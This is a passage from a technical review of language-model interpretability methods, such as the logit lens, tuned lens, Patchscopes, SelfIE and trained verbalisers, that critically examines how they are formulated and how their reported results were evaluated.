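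The same thing happens in causal tracing, an older patching method. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used it to find where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, recalls facts. The researchers added noise to the embeddings of a subject's name, then restored single hidden states from a clean run to see which ones brought back the right answer. The noisy text acts as the target prompt, but it makes no difference when the last vector at the last token is restored, because this always brings back the original scores.

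Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their formula. This is probably shorthand, since they describe the step as the model's own computation on its last-layer state. Taken literally, the formula would define a different lens, which would give "jazz" 95% in the toy model.

The modified logit lens for GPT-Neo fits the Patchscopes framework less neatly because it keeps the model's last layer. Its target layer is L − 1, and the attention in the remaining layer reads other positions. Reproducing it as a Patchscope requires specifying what those positions hold, so the target prompt matters again.

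### Why a lens stops at one token

Suppose the model picks a first token t1 from the lens distribution, adds it to the target prompt and continues. To choose the second token, it runs all its layers at the new position. Attention in any layer reads what the earlier positions held after the layer below, so the last layer reads states from layer L − 1. The patched vector exists only after layer L, where no attention can reach it. The probability of the first two tokens is then

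P(t1, t2 | h) = P(t1 | h) · P(t2 | T, t1)

The last factor doesn't contain h, so every token after the first depends on the hidden state only through the first token. The model continues the target prompt as if someone had typed t1 at the end. The claim that T has no effect is therefore true only of the first token.

In the earlier example, one hidden state leads to "New York" or "San Diego" and the other to "New Diego" or "San York". Both give "New" and "San" 50% each as the first token. If we patch either state in unchanged after the last layer, the model produces the same texts with the same probabilities, however long it writes. Training a better f could change which token comes first, as the attribute lens does when it outputs "trumpet", but it still couldn't pass any other information from the hidden state to the second token.

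With an earlier target layer, every later position can attend to the patched vector in the layers above l*. The last factor becomes P(t2 | T, t1, h), so the model can generate "York" for one state and "Diego" for the other.

The layers above l* must also use the vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this with two-step questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They took the hidden state at the end of the question, which should represent Microsoft, and patched it in at the token before "the company" in the same question. In Vicuna 13B, this worked best with target layers 6 to 16. They think later target layers fail because the model has already processed "CEO of" and copied the result to the last position. If so, a target layer can be too late even when it is well below L.

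### Linear shortcuts

The tuned lens wasn't the only method in early 2023 to put a learned map between a middle layer and the output. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used linear regression to fit a matrix from each layer l to each later layer l′. The matrix A minimises

sum over examples of ‖A h(l) − h(l′)‖²

which is the squared distance between the estimated and the true hidden state. Their training data was one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Unlike the tuned lens's translator, the map has no constant b.

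When l′ is the last layer, passing the result to the output step gives another lens. In the largest GPT-2, this lens's top token matched the model's final prediction 28 to 45% of the time in the early layers. Up to layer 44 of 48, the lens beat direct readings without a matrix by more than 20 percentage points. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) fits a smaller version with the same kind of loss, replacing A with two narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is 1% of the hidden state's length. For a hidden state of 1,600 entries, the two matrices contain 51,200 numbers instead of A's 2.56 million.

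Yom Din and colleagues also wanted to save computation by stopping a run once the confidence of an intermediate prediction seemed high enough. With a target of 95% agreement with the full model, their maps saved about 3.3 layers on average in a 24-layer GPT-2, compared with 1.4 for direct readings.

They also tried target layers before the last one. They ran some of the model's layers normally, used a matrix to skip others, then resumed normal computation. Some of these schemes predicted the final output better than a single jump to the end. So they were already varying the mapping and the target layer in March 2023, ten months before Patchscopes, but they kept the prompt the same.

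### The configurations side by side

Ghandeharioun and colleagues list the settings that would reproduce each older method. The table follows their list, with corrections from the original papers, and adds SelfIE.

| Method | Target prompt | Target layer | Mapping f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Any | Last | Identity |
| Tuned lens | Any | Last | Affine |
| Linear shortcuts, used as a lens | Any | Last | Linear |
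| Attribute lens | Any | Last | Affine, one per relation |
| Future Lens | Generic prompt or learned soft prompt | Same as source | Identity |
| Causal tracing | Source prompt with noise on the subject | Same as source | Identity |
| Attention knockout | Source prompt | Several | Zero vector |
| Token identity Patchscope | Repeated tokens, then a placeholder | Same as source | Identity |
| Attribute Patchscope | "The largest city in x" | Every layer in turn | Identity |
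| Entity description Patchscope | Names with descriptions, then x | Same as source | Identity |
| The same, with a larger target model | Names with descriptions, then x | Same as source | Affine |
| SelfIE | A message to summarise | Layer 3 | Identity, at five positions |

The four methods that patch after the last layer can't ask a question through the prompt, so the attribute lens has to specify the relation in f. (The original list gives the source prompt as the attribute lens's target prompt, but with the last layer as the target, any prompt would do.)

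With an earlier target layer, we can use the prompt to choose what to decode, and the model's own layers can replace a trained mapping. A lens skips the layers between l and L, so f has to approximate their effect. With the token identity prompt, the model runs those layers, which takes more computation but no training. If we also kept the source prompt and patched a vector back into its own place, we would get the model's normal output. We would learn nothing about the vector from that output, because attention could still retrieve any necessary information from the original text.

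### Methods that fit badly

Some methods, such as Future Lens, fit the scheme only loosely. The original list describes Future Lens as a linear mapping combined with a generic or learned prompt, but Pal and colleagues never combined the two. They transplanted hidden states unchanged, and their linear predictors had no target prompt. The predictor that estimates a final-layer state fits the scheme as another lens, with its target at a later token. The predictor that scores the vocabulary directly doesn't use the model's output step and is closer to a probe.

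Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another in chosen layers, to test whether the model's output depends on that connection. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used it to study how models retrieve facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues represent it as patching in a zero vector. But replacing the whole hidden state at "Davis" with zeros would remove its information for every position that attends to it, whereas a knockout can block "the" from attending to "Davis" and leave every other connection intact.

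The list also includes an image-captioning method, *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), but wrongly gives its target as the last layer. The method projects image features into the language model's input space as a series of soft prompt vectors, so every layer can process them. If the last layer were the target, the caption could depend on the image only through its first token.

Chen and colleagues use five placeholders in SelfIE. These would fit the definition if it allowed a set of target positions, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest patching several tokens at once as future work.

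Probes are outside the scheme, and the original list marks their configuration as not applicable. A sentiment probe sends the hidden state to its own classifier and never runs a target model. One could make it fit by choosing an f that outputs a vector the model unembeds as either "positive" or "negative". The definition seems to permit this, since f may be a complex function that draws on other data. But if f can perform the whole analysis, almost any method that reads a hidden state is a Patchscope, and the term conveys very little.

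### A different tuned lens

The reduction works for any affine map, regardless of how it is trained. However, the "tuned lens" that Ghandeharioun and colleagues use as a baseline in their experiments differs from the one Belrose and colleagues trained. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fit A and b by least squares to bring A h + b close to the final hidden state, so their baseline is in effect a linear shortcut with an added constant. Belrose and colleagues instead minimise the KL divergence between output distributions.

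One estimate can have a lower squared error than another but a higher KL loss. In the toy model, the true final state is (7, 5, 1). An estimate of (14, 10, 2) has a squared error of 75, but the normalisation removes the difference in length, so the output is exactly right. An estimate of (5, 7, 1) has a squared error of 8, but its output is 0.15 bits away from the model's. In a real model, entries that vary a lot also have a strong influence on the least-squares fit, whether or not they matter much for the prediction.

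The baseline was also trained on much less data than the original tuned lens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used 10,000 examples, each with one pair of hidden states, while Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens. In Vicuna 13B, each entry of the estimated state needs 5,120 weights and a constant, so there were only about two examples per fitted parameter. The original tuned lens might therefore have done better, but measuring by how much would require running it on the same test. Yom Din and colleagues had already suggested comparing the two ways of training.

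### Does the unification explain anything?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that formulating the source and target settings "is not in itself a contribution of this work". They think the notation is useful because it connects methods that seem unrelated, makes improved versions easy to find, and shows which combinations nobody has tried.

Some of these connections were known before Patchscopes. Belrose and colleagues had described the tuned lens as "stitching" a middle layer onto the unembedding, a term they took from a 2015 method that joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Hernandez and colleagues had introduced the attribute lens as a variation on the logit lens. Researchers also didn't need the Patchscopes notation to find better configurations, since Future Lens and SelfIE both use earlier target layers without it.

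Putting two methods in one table can also hide a difference in purpose. In causal tracing, researchers know the right answer and measure how much of its probability a restored state brings back. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the average probability was 27.0% in the clean run, and restoring the most effective state at the subject's last token brought it back to 19.5%. This shows that the state matters for the answer, but it doesn't describe what the state contains. Researchers can use a lens or a description prompt when they don't know what to look for.

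Still, the reduction explains why the lenses have a one-token limit and why we can't ask them a question through the prompt. Both follow from choosing the last layer as the target, which wasn't obvious from the lens formulas because they have no target layer to change. The reduction also shows which repairs can work. A larger vocabulary or a better translator may improve the first token, but only an earlier target layer lets the hidden state directly influence the rest of a phrase. The captioning example shows that the argument can also reveal a mistake in the list that came with it.

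The reduction explains less about the early layers. An earlier target layer may let the model's own layers process a prediction encoded in an unfamiliar basis, but no target layer can recover a prediction that the model hasn't computed yet.

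## How far did generated descriptions overcome the limits of the lenses?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested Patchscopes on the lenses' own task, estimating a model's next token from an earlier layer. Patching did better than the lenses in the middle and later layers but didn't help in the first ten, where the lenses do worst. Their other experiments, like the main test of SelfIE, require facts and descriptions that a lens can't produce. They compare patching with probes, reference texts or ordinary prompting, so they show what it can recover but not how far it outperforms a lens.

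### Predicting the next token

For the next-token test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J and Pythia 12B. They drew 12,000 random samples from the Pile and cut each off at a random point. They fitted the maps for their tuned lens on 10,000 samples and kept the other 2,000 for evaluation. At each layer, they decoded the hidden state at the last position with the logit lens, the tuned lens and the token identity prompt. The repeated tokens in this prompt lead the model to repeat whatever the patched vector represents.

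Each method received two scores. Precision@1 is the share of samples on which the method's top token matches the model's final top token. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's final output gives to the method's top token, so it penalizes near misses less than large errors. In the toy model, the lens printed "jazz" at the middle layer, while the final output was "trumpet". Precision@1 counts this as an error. But the final output still gave "jazz" 14%, so its surprisal is 2.8 bits, compared with 0.5 bits for "trumpet" and far more for a token with almost no probability.

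From layer 10 upwards, the token identity prompt beat both lenses in all four models. The gain was largest in layers 18 to 22, at up to 98%. That figure is presumably relative, which would mean patching nearly doubled the score. Below layer 10, all three methods did badly, though the tuned lens did slightly better than the other two, which were about equal.

The gain in the middle layers suggests that the hidden state often holds enough information to produce the prediction, but in a form that the model's remaining layers must convert before W_U can read it. Because patching runs those layers and a lens skips them, some of the improvement may come from extra computation on the vector. Patching's lead over the tuned lens is also less certain than its lead over the logit lens, because the tuned lens baseline was the least-squares version, fitted on far less data than the original tuned lens.

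Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that early hidden states in most cases "carry the prediction information regardless of their context". Their results support this for layers near the middle of the models, but not for the first ten layers, which are a quarter of Vicuna 13B's layers and more than a third of GPT-J's.

The researchers repeated the test across models, using learned affine maps to patch states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B and from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B. With the best pairs of source and target layers, precision reached about 70% for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Patching states into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

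### Describing names in the early layers

To find out what the early layers do contain, Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B on the names of the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of factual questions. They ran each name by itself, saved the hidden state at its last token after each of the first ten layers, and patched that state into the entity description prompt at the same layer. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions changed as follows.

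| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by ruling queens and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work |

At first, the hidden state at "Wales" identifies only the country. Attention then seems to bring in the earlier words of the name, until the state identifies one person. A lens at the same position estimates what comes after "Wales", so even a perfectly accurate lens might print "was" or a comma.

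When the hidden state holds only part of a name, the model can produce an odd description by adding details that the state doesn't contain. With "Nineteen Eighty-Four" in Pythia 12B, the model described the Four Seasons hotel chain at layer 1, the seasons of the year at layer 2, and a Chinese football club at layer 3. The researchers think that the layer 3 state covered "ighty-Four" and that the model treated "ighty" as part of "Mighty Lions". By layer 4, the model described Orwell's novel.

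These are selected examples, and the researchers decided by hand what each description referred to. For all 400 names, they also measured how closely the descriptions matched Wikipedia's, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Average scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and they were much lower for the rare names. Two other measures gave similar trends, including one that compares the meaning of sentences instead of their wording.

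ROUGE-L is a rough measure of whether the model has identified the right person. The prompt contains the line "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", so a model that copied "American actor" would score well on any American actor in the test, even if the hidden state held no information about who the actor was. But copying doesn't easily explain why the scores rose from layer to layer, because the prompt's wording was the same for every layer.

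The larger Vicuna model was better at describing the smaller one's states for both popular and rare names. But a larger target model is not always better. In the Pythia family, patching into the 12B model didn't help in the same way, because the 6.9B model described names better.

### Why the scores fall after layer 5

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that placeholder contamination causes the later decline, because "x" leaves traces in the layers below the patch. Their examples from Vicuna 13B fit this explanation. For "Dwayne Johnson", the model described an actor and wrestler up to layer 6, but by layer 8 it described a variable that could stand for any number of things. For "James Bond" at layer 10, it described a variable that gives the number of a film in the series, a description that combines the name with the placeholder.

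The researchers didn't measure how often this happens. Their examples from Pythia 12B show no such drift up to layer 10, so some models may be more prone to it than others.

The attribute experiment described below gives the contamination explanation some support, because late target layers also did worse there. But a test by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that contamination isn't the only possible cause. They patched the last token of a multi-token word into the input of Llama2-7B, which leaves no earlier trace of a placeholder. Their success rate still peaked at source layers of around 5 to 7 and then declined. This may be because vectors from later layers are less like what the first layer normally receives. Or the whole name may become harder to recover from the state as later layers add other information. To separate these causes, one could hold the source layer fixed and vary only the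 target layer, then do the reverse, with the same names and prompt.

### How both early results can hold

In the same early layers, patching failed to predict the next token but produced recognisable descriptions of names. The next-token test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the model's output, while the description test checks whether the answer identifies what the input refers to.

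The results best fit two of the three explanations for early-layer failure, that early states mostly hold information about the input and that the model hasn't computed its prediction yet. At layer 6, the state at "Wales" can identify Diana before the model has settled how the text continues. The token identity prompt might even decode an early state accurately and still score zero. If the model repeats "the" from the last state of "Miles Davis plays the", the test counts an error because the final prediction is "trumpet".

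The names were also easy cases in one respect, because each source prompt contained only the name and the researchers took the state at its last token, where models combine the name's tokens. The next-token test used random cut-off points in ordinary text, where the continuation may depend on a word fifty tokens back. The state there may also contain less to describe.

So patching overcame the early-layer limit mainly by changing the question. Researchers can make part of the same change with a lens. Kaplan and colleagues used a version that compares hidden states with the input embeddings. For 93.2% of the split words, it found the original word in at least one layer of Llama2-7B. For words that the tokenizer split because of typos, it found the correctly spelled word 66% of the time.

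### Writing out words of several tokens

For words that have no vector in the vocabulary, the best evidence is again from Kaplan and colleagues. In their patching test, Llama2-7B wrote out more than three quarters of the multi-token words from a hidden state at at least one layer. A lens can't do this with the normal vocabulary. The share of words recovered also rose and then fell across layers in three later models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, and Llama3-8B and Yi-6B recovered a larger share than Llama2-7B.

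To identify the word, the model evidently needed the information that attention brings in from the earlier pieces, not just the ending. The last piece of "unhappiness" is a strong clue, because few English words end in "appiness". But that piece is present from the start, and the success rate rose sharply only around layers 3 and 4.

However, all the words and names in these tests are real, so what the model has learned about the language could help it complete a partly decoded one. A harder test would use an invented place name such as "New Diego", because a model relying on learned patterns would tend to write a real name instead.

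### Extracting facts about a subject

The main quantitative evidence on attributes comes from GPT-J. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took facts from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset of relations and, for each fact, sampled five short Wikipedia passages that mention the subject. They saved the hidden state at the subject's last token and patched it into a prompt such as "The largest city in x". After filtering, they had 12 tasks with 1,453 data points. They compared the results with those of a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier trained separately for each layer.

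Patching was significantly more accurate than the probe on six of the 12 tasks and significantly less accurate on one. The other five showed no significant difference. The table gives the average accuracy over all source layers for eight of the tasks.

| Subject → attribute | Probe | Patchscope | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company → CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% | Patchscope better |
| Food → country of origin | 5.1% | 63.8% | Patchscope better |
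| Country → currency | 17.7% | 51.0% | Patchscope better |
| Fruit → outside colour | 35.5% | 71.0% | Patchscope better |
| Substance → phase | 73.8% | 91.9% | Patchscope better |
| Product → company | 58.9% | 63.2% | None |
| Athlete → sport | 53.8% | 46.3% | None |
| Object → broader category | 65.6% | 54.8% | Probe better |

The scoring rules favoured patching, which makes its 43-point lead for CEOs less decisive than it looks. The researchers patched each hidden state into every target layer and counted a success if any of the generated texts contained the answer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so patching got 28 tries per state, while the probe got one. If each try had a 10% chance of containing the answer by luck, and the tries were independent, at least one of the 28 would succeed 95% of the time. Neighbouring target layers probably give similar text, so the true effect is smaller, but it could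 still be large for an attribute with few possible values.

The answer could also appear anywhere in the 20 generated tokens, so a model that wrote "solid, liquid or gas" would be counted as correct about the phase of every substance. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which uses Patchscopes to study multi-step reasoning, warns that text generated from shallow layers can be noisy and mention the target entity by accident. To address this, it filters the outputs by sentence similarity and reports both raw and filtered results.

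The probe had very little training data. Six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 data points, which the researchers had to split between training and testing. The probe also can't output a label that is missing from its training data. Nearly every company has its own CEO, so a probe trained on some companies has no label for the CEO of another. The researchers left out seven further tasks on which the probe scored zero, including capital cities and fathers. Being limited to labels from training is a real disadvantage of probes, and Patchscopes was designed to avoid it. But a low probe score here doesn't show that the CEO was hard to decode linearly from the hidden state.

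The reported p-values (below 0.00001 for the six wins) are also probably too low. The significance tests compare the two methods layer by layer and treat each layer as a separate observation, but adjacent layers have very similar hidden states, so there are far fewer independent observations than layers.

A further filter kept only facts that GPT-J stated when the prompt contained the subject's name in ordinary text. This excluded failures caused by missing knowledge, and plain text would have scored 100% on the remaining facts. The 47.8% for CEOs therefore measures how well a hidden state can replace the company's name, averaged over source layers that include some poor ones. The filter also excluded facts that a hidden state might encode but GPT-J doesn't output, which are among the most interesting to find.

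The closest comparison with a lens comes from an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, which used the same model and set of relations as the Patchscope test. Their linear maps matched GPT-J's answers 6% of the time for CEOs and 7% for fathers, while the Patchscope scored 47.8% and 25.3%. For capital cities, the linear map did better, with 88% to the Patchscope's 61.6%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the maps started from a middle layer and had to match only the first token of the answer, while patching got many tries at the full answer. Still, the pattern makes sense, since a linear map can work very well when there are few possible answers, and the model's own nonlinear layers help most with relations that a single matrix can't represent.

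### Tracking objects in a text game

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on the condition of an object after a series of actions, which is closer to a relation. They generated 12,900 examples with TextWorld, a program that creates text-based games. In one, the player is in a bedroom with a closed wooden door and opens an antique trunk. The model must then use the hidden state at the last mention of the door to decide whether the door is open or closed. They removed correlations that would have let a probe guess the answer from the object or the story alone.

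The evaluation used 3,400 examples, and the other 9,500 were set aside for training linear probes. SelfIE's accuracy of 60 to 80% was close to that of a probe trained on 100 examples. SelfIE itself needed no training examples, which makes it useful when labels aren't available.

Chen and colleagues say SelfIE recovers 60 to 80% of the information about an object's condition. That overstates the result, because guessing between the two conditions would be right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and 80% is three fifths of the way. The target prompt also named the object and offered both conditions, so the test doesn't show that SelfIE can describe a situation unprompted. The paper's examples of free descriptions, such as an account of how the model reasons about the thickness of syrup, are more ambitious but have no accuracy scores.

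SelfIE did better with states from later layers, whereas attributes in GPT-J became harder to extract there. The source prompts may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues told the model to track the objects closely because a question would follow, and ended the prompt with the object's name. The model was then likely to write the object's condition next. Hernandez and colleagues saw something similar with athletes, whose sport could still be decoded from later layers when it was the next token.

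### Answering questions in two steps

In their last experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used patching to correct a model's reasoning. Vicuna 13B may correctly answer that Microsoft created Visual Basic Script and name Microsoft's CEO, yet fail when a question combines the two facts. They patched the hidden state that should represent Microsoft into the end of "The current CEO of", which left the model only one step to complete.

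Patchscopes tested patching on 46 two-step questions, selected from 1,104 generated questions because Vicuna could answer both steps separately. Patching gave the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 35.71% when the prompt began with a request to think step by step and 19.57% for ordinary generation.

That is 23 correct answers, compared with 9 for ordinary generation. With so few cases, the 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The questions also lacked variety, since 33 of the 46 were about which country a food comes from. The figure for step-by-step prompting doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 46, but it fits 15 out of 42, so that baseline may have used a slightly different set of questions.

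As with attributes, the researchers counted a question as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, which allows 1,600 combinations, while each baseline got a single attempt. The researchers also used their knowledge of where the first step of each question ended. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and say it isn't a direct contest with step-by-step prompting.

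The result shows that a hidden state can represent something the text never names, in a form that later computation can use. It provides less evidence about generated descriptions, because in this method the model never states what the inserted vector represents.

### Retests on newer models

The 2024 experiments used models that are now old, but researchers have since tried untrained patching on newer ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the token identity prompt with the logit lens on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing the training data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts, took the difference between their hidden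 states at a middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five positions.

When they patched these averages into the token identity prompt, a grading model judged 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position to be relevant to the fine-tuning topic. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The logit lens gave weaker results. This agrees with the 2024 finding that patching works better than the logit lens in the middle layers, although the newer result concerns differences between hidden states rather than the states themselves.

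The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Minder and colleagues used the logit lens as it was but had a language model choose the best length for each vector before patching it. The logit lens doesn't need this adjustment, because the normalisation removes differences in length. In a patched run, the layers above add their updates to the inserted vector. These updates soon outweigh a vector that is too short and barely change one that is too long. *Superscopes* (2025) deliberately uses this sensitivity to length by amplifying vectors before insertion. It also reports that existing methods of this kind rarely succeed on the separate updates that feedforward networks add to the residual stream.

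*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports the most negative retest, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics. To make each vector, the researchers ran the model on "Tell me about" followed by the topic, saved a hidden state from layer 19 and subtracted the average over topics. They then inserted the vector at the input of a prompt that asks for its meaning, and checked whether the generated description was closer to the right topic than to any other. Without training, it was for 0.04% of held-out topics. When they tried six lengths for each vector, the figure rose to 1.3%.

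Training a small adapter, which multiplies the vector by one number and adds a constant vector b, then raised accuracy to 79.4% while the model stayed frozen. Replacing the single number with a full matrix raised it to 93.7%. The constant b can't have identified the topics, because it is the same for all of them. The vector therefore already contained the topic, and the unmodified model could describe it once the adapter had put the vector in a suitable form.

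The researchers also tested the adapters on features from sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many directions, each meant to represent one concept. They had the model write text to match each description and measured how often that text activated the feature. The last two columns below give this rate for two collections of features.

| Mapping | Right topic | Goodfire features | Llama Scope features |
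|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.3% | 36.4% | 30.1% |
| One number and b, trained on topics | 79.4% | 47.0% | 39.3% |
| Full matrix and b, trained on topics | 93.7% | 32.0% | 22.1% |
| One number and b, trained on Goodfire features | 8.4% | 59.2% | 47.6% |

Untrained patching failed almost completely on topics but did moderately well on the features, so its success depends heavily on the kind of vector. Training solves part of this problem but makes the method somewhat less general. The full matrix was the best method for topics but did worse than untrained patching on the features.

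The 1.3% is not an estimate of how well Patchscopes works in general. In most of the 2024 experiments, the researchers inserted complete hidden states, often at the layer they came from. Here, the researchers removed the average, reset the length and inserted the result at the input, where the model normally receives token embeddings. Each change makes the vector less like those the receiving layer normally processes.

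Other recent studies use untrained patching mainly as a baseline for trained verbalisers, which are models fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) treats Patchscopes as its own method without the fine-tuning. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) evaluates SelfIE and Patchscopes on the same test set as the trained methods, and picks the best source layer for each. Its version of Patchscopes inserts the vector at an early layer and asks the question directly, without the worked examples in the original few-shot prompts. In 2024, the token identity prompt, which includes such examples, generally beat a prompt with no pattern to continue, so the missing examples could partly explain any low score for the adapted version.

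## How can one tell whether the description comes from the hidden state?

A lens does very little computation on a hidden state, so it can add few facts that the hidden state doesn't contain. A model that generates a description runs the hidden state through dozens of layers, which hold most of what the model learned in training. Those layers can turn a small amount of information into a long paragraph that sounds accurate.

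Suppose the vector that SelfIE described as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" encoded only the mountain. The remark about tourists may well be true, but the model may have represented nothing about tourism when it processed the original text. Someone using the description to find out why the model recommended a trip to Nepal could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

A fluent statement that the hidden state doesn't support is a confabulation, even if it is true. Confabulations are hard to spot because checking whether a statement about Everest is true doesn't show whether the model got it from the hidden state.

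Because the layers above the patch can add information, Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that a successful decoding reveals what "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation". What can be decoded therefore depends on both the representation and the decoder. Similarly, a postcode doesn't contain a street name, but anyone with the right directory can use it to look up the street, and a better directory gives more information from the same postcode.

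### SelfIE's relevancy score

Chen and colleagues try to separate the two sources word by word. Write I for the target prompt, h for the inserted hidden state and t(i) for the i-th token of the description. Its relevancy score is

score(i) = P( t(i) | I, earlier tokens, h ) − P( t(i) | I, earlier tokens )

The first term is the token's probability with the hidden state inserted, and the second is its probability with the placeholder left unchanged. The earlier tokens of the description are the same in both. The following made-up numbers illustrate this for the Everest sentence.

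| Word | Probability with the vector | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Everest | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| tourist | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

"Tourist" scores close to zero because the preceding words, "Mount Everest is a popular", already make it likely. Chen and colleagues show the scores as highlighting, so a reader would see a strong colour on "Mount Everest" and almost none on the rest.

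However, the formula can miss information that the vector encodes. If the vector identifies the Eiffel Tower and the model has already written "Eiffel", then "Tower" scores about zero because it is nearly certain with or without the vector.

High scores can mislead too. Suppose the reply begins "The mountain in the message is in", and the vector raises the probability of "Nepal" from 0.02 to 0.70. The score is 0.68, but the vector may have encoded only Everest, with the model's layers supplying the country. The score can detect when the model infers a fact from words it has already written, but not when its layers infer the fact directly from the vector.

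A high score for "Mount" relative to an untouched placeholder doesn't show that the vector represents Everest specifically, because any vector about mountains would make "Mount" more likely. Using a Kilimanjaro vector as the baseline would be a stricter test. Also, because the score is a difference, a word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.04 scores only 0.039, although the vector made it forty times as likely.

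### Benchmarks that the input text can solve

A description can also draw entirely on the hidden state and still be uninformative. If it only restates the model's input, the researcher could have read that input directly. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual benchmarks require "privileged" information, which one can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

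The experiments used six relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset and two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Besides Patchscopes, they tested LatentQA, a 2024 method by Pan and colleagues that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about hidden states. For the baseline, the same model, without fine-tuning, read the original text followed by the question and received no hidden states.

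In a second test, they trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstruction. The table shows the results for Llama, with the scores for Patchscopes and LatentQA averaged over source layers 1 to 15.

| Subject → attribute | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
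|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → currency | 31% | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Food → country | 21% | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete → position | 41% | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete → sport | 73% | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Product → company | 32% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Star → constellation | 28% | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 38% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

On average, the methods with access to the hidden states did no better than the text alone. LatentQA was significantly better than the text alone on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. Patchscopes did much worse overall, even though it again got one try per target layer. With Ministral, the text alone averaged 68%, compared with 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes.

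LatentQA must still have used the hidden states in these tests, because it wasn't given the original text and had to identify the country from the vectors before it could name the currency. But it could have done this by recovering the word "Japan" and then using knowledge from its own training to name the yen. The success of the reconstructed text shows that this is possible. A correct answer on these benchmarks therefore shows that the input survives in the hidden states, but not whether the inspected model had retrieved anything about it.

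Patchscopes' own attribute test has the same weakness, since it used only facts that GPT-J could state from plain text.

### Whose knowledge is it?

In most of these experiments the decoder is a copy of the inspected model, so both encode the same facts, and a correct answer could come from either. Li and colleagues separated the two sources by giving the inspected model knowledge that the decoder lacked. They invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and wrote biographies and interviews about them. They fine-tuned the inspected model on these texts, but not the decoder. They then ran the inspected model on prompts about the people and asked the decoder about their attributes.

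In the first version of this dataset, called PersonaQA, the attributes fit the names, so a person with a Brazilian-sounding name is likely to come from Brazil. LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and accuracy for countries fell to 3%. Given hidden states from the model trained on the shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so its answers were apparently guesses based on the names.

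In the third version, the people and their attributes were made up, including the foods and countries. Both verbalisers scored zero on every question, although the inspected model had learned the facts. This is a harsh test, since the verbaliser had to write words it had never seen, but it is a realistic problem for anyone hoping to discover something unexpected in a model.

Finally, Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the invented facts too, using a dataset with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute. They then used the same verbaliser on hidden states from a model that had never seen those facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

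| Who knows the invented facts? | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected model only (earlier dataset) | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 24% | 35% |
| The verbaliser only | 27% | 37% |

A verbaliser that accurately reported the inspected model's knowledge would score about zero in the last row, apart from lucky guesses. The actual verbaliser did as well there as when the inspected model had the relevant knowledge, so the answers came from the verbaliser. Some of the correct ones were probably guesses, because a random choice among ten possible values is right about 10% of the time and Patchscopes makes many attempts.

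The middle row doesn't prove that the verbaliser missed something obvious, because the informed model's hidden states may have held little about the attributes in an accessible form. A linear probe trained on those states averaged only 25%. Li and colleagues also tested only 8-billion-parameter models, mostly on short factual questions.

### Training a verbaliser on questions with known answers

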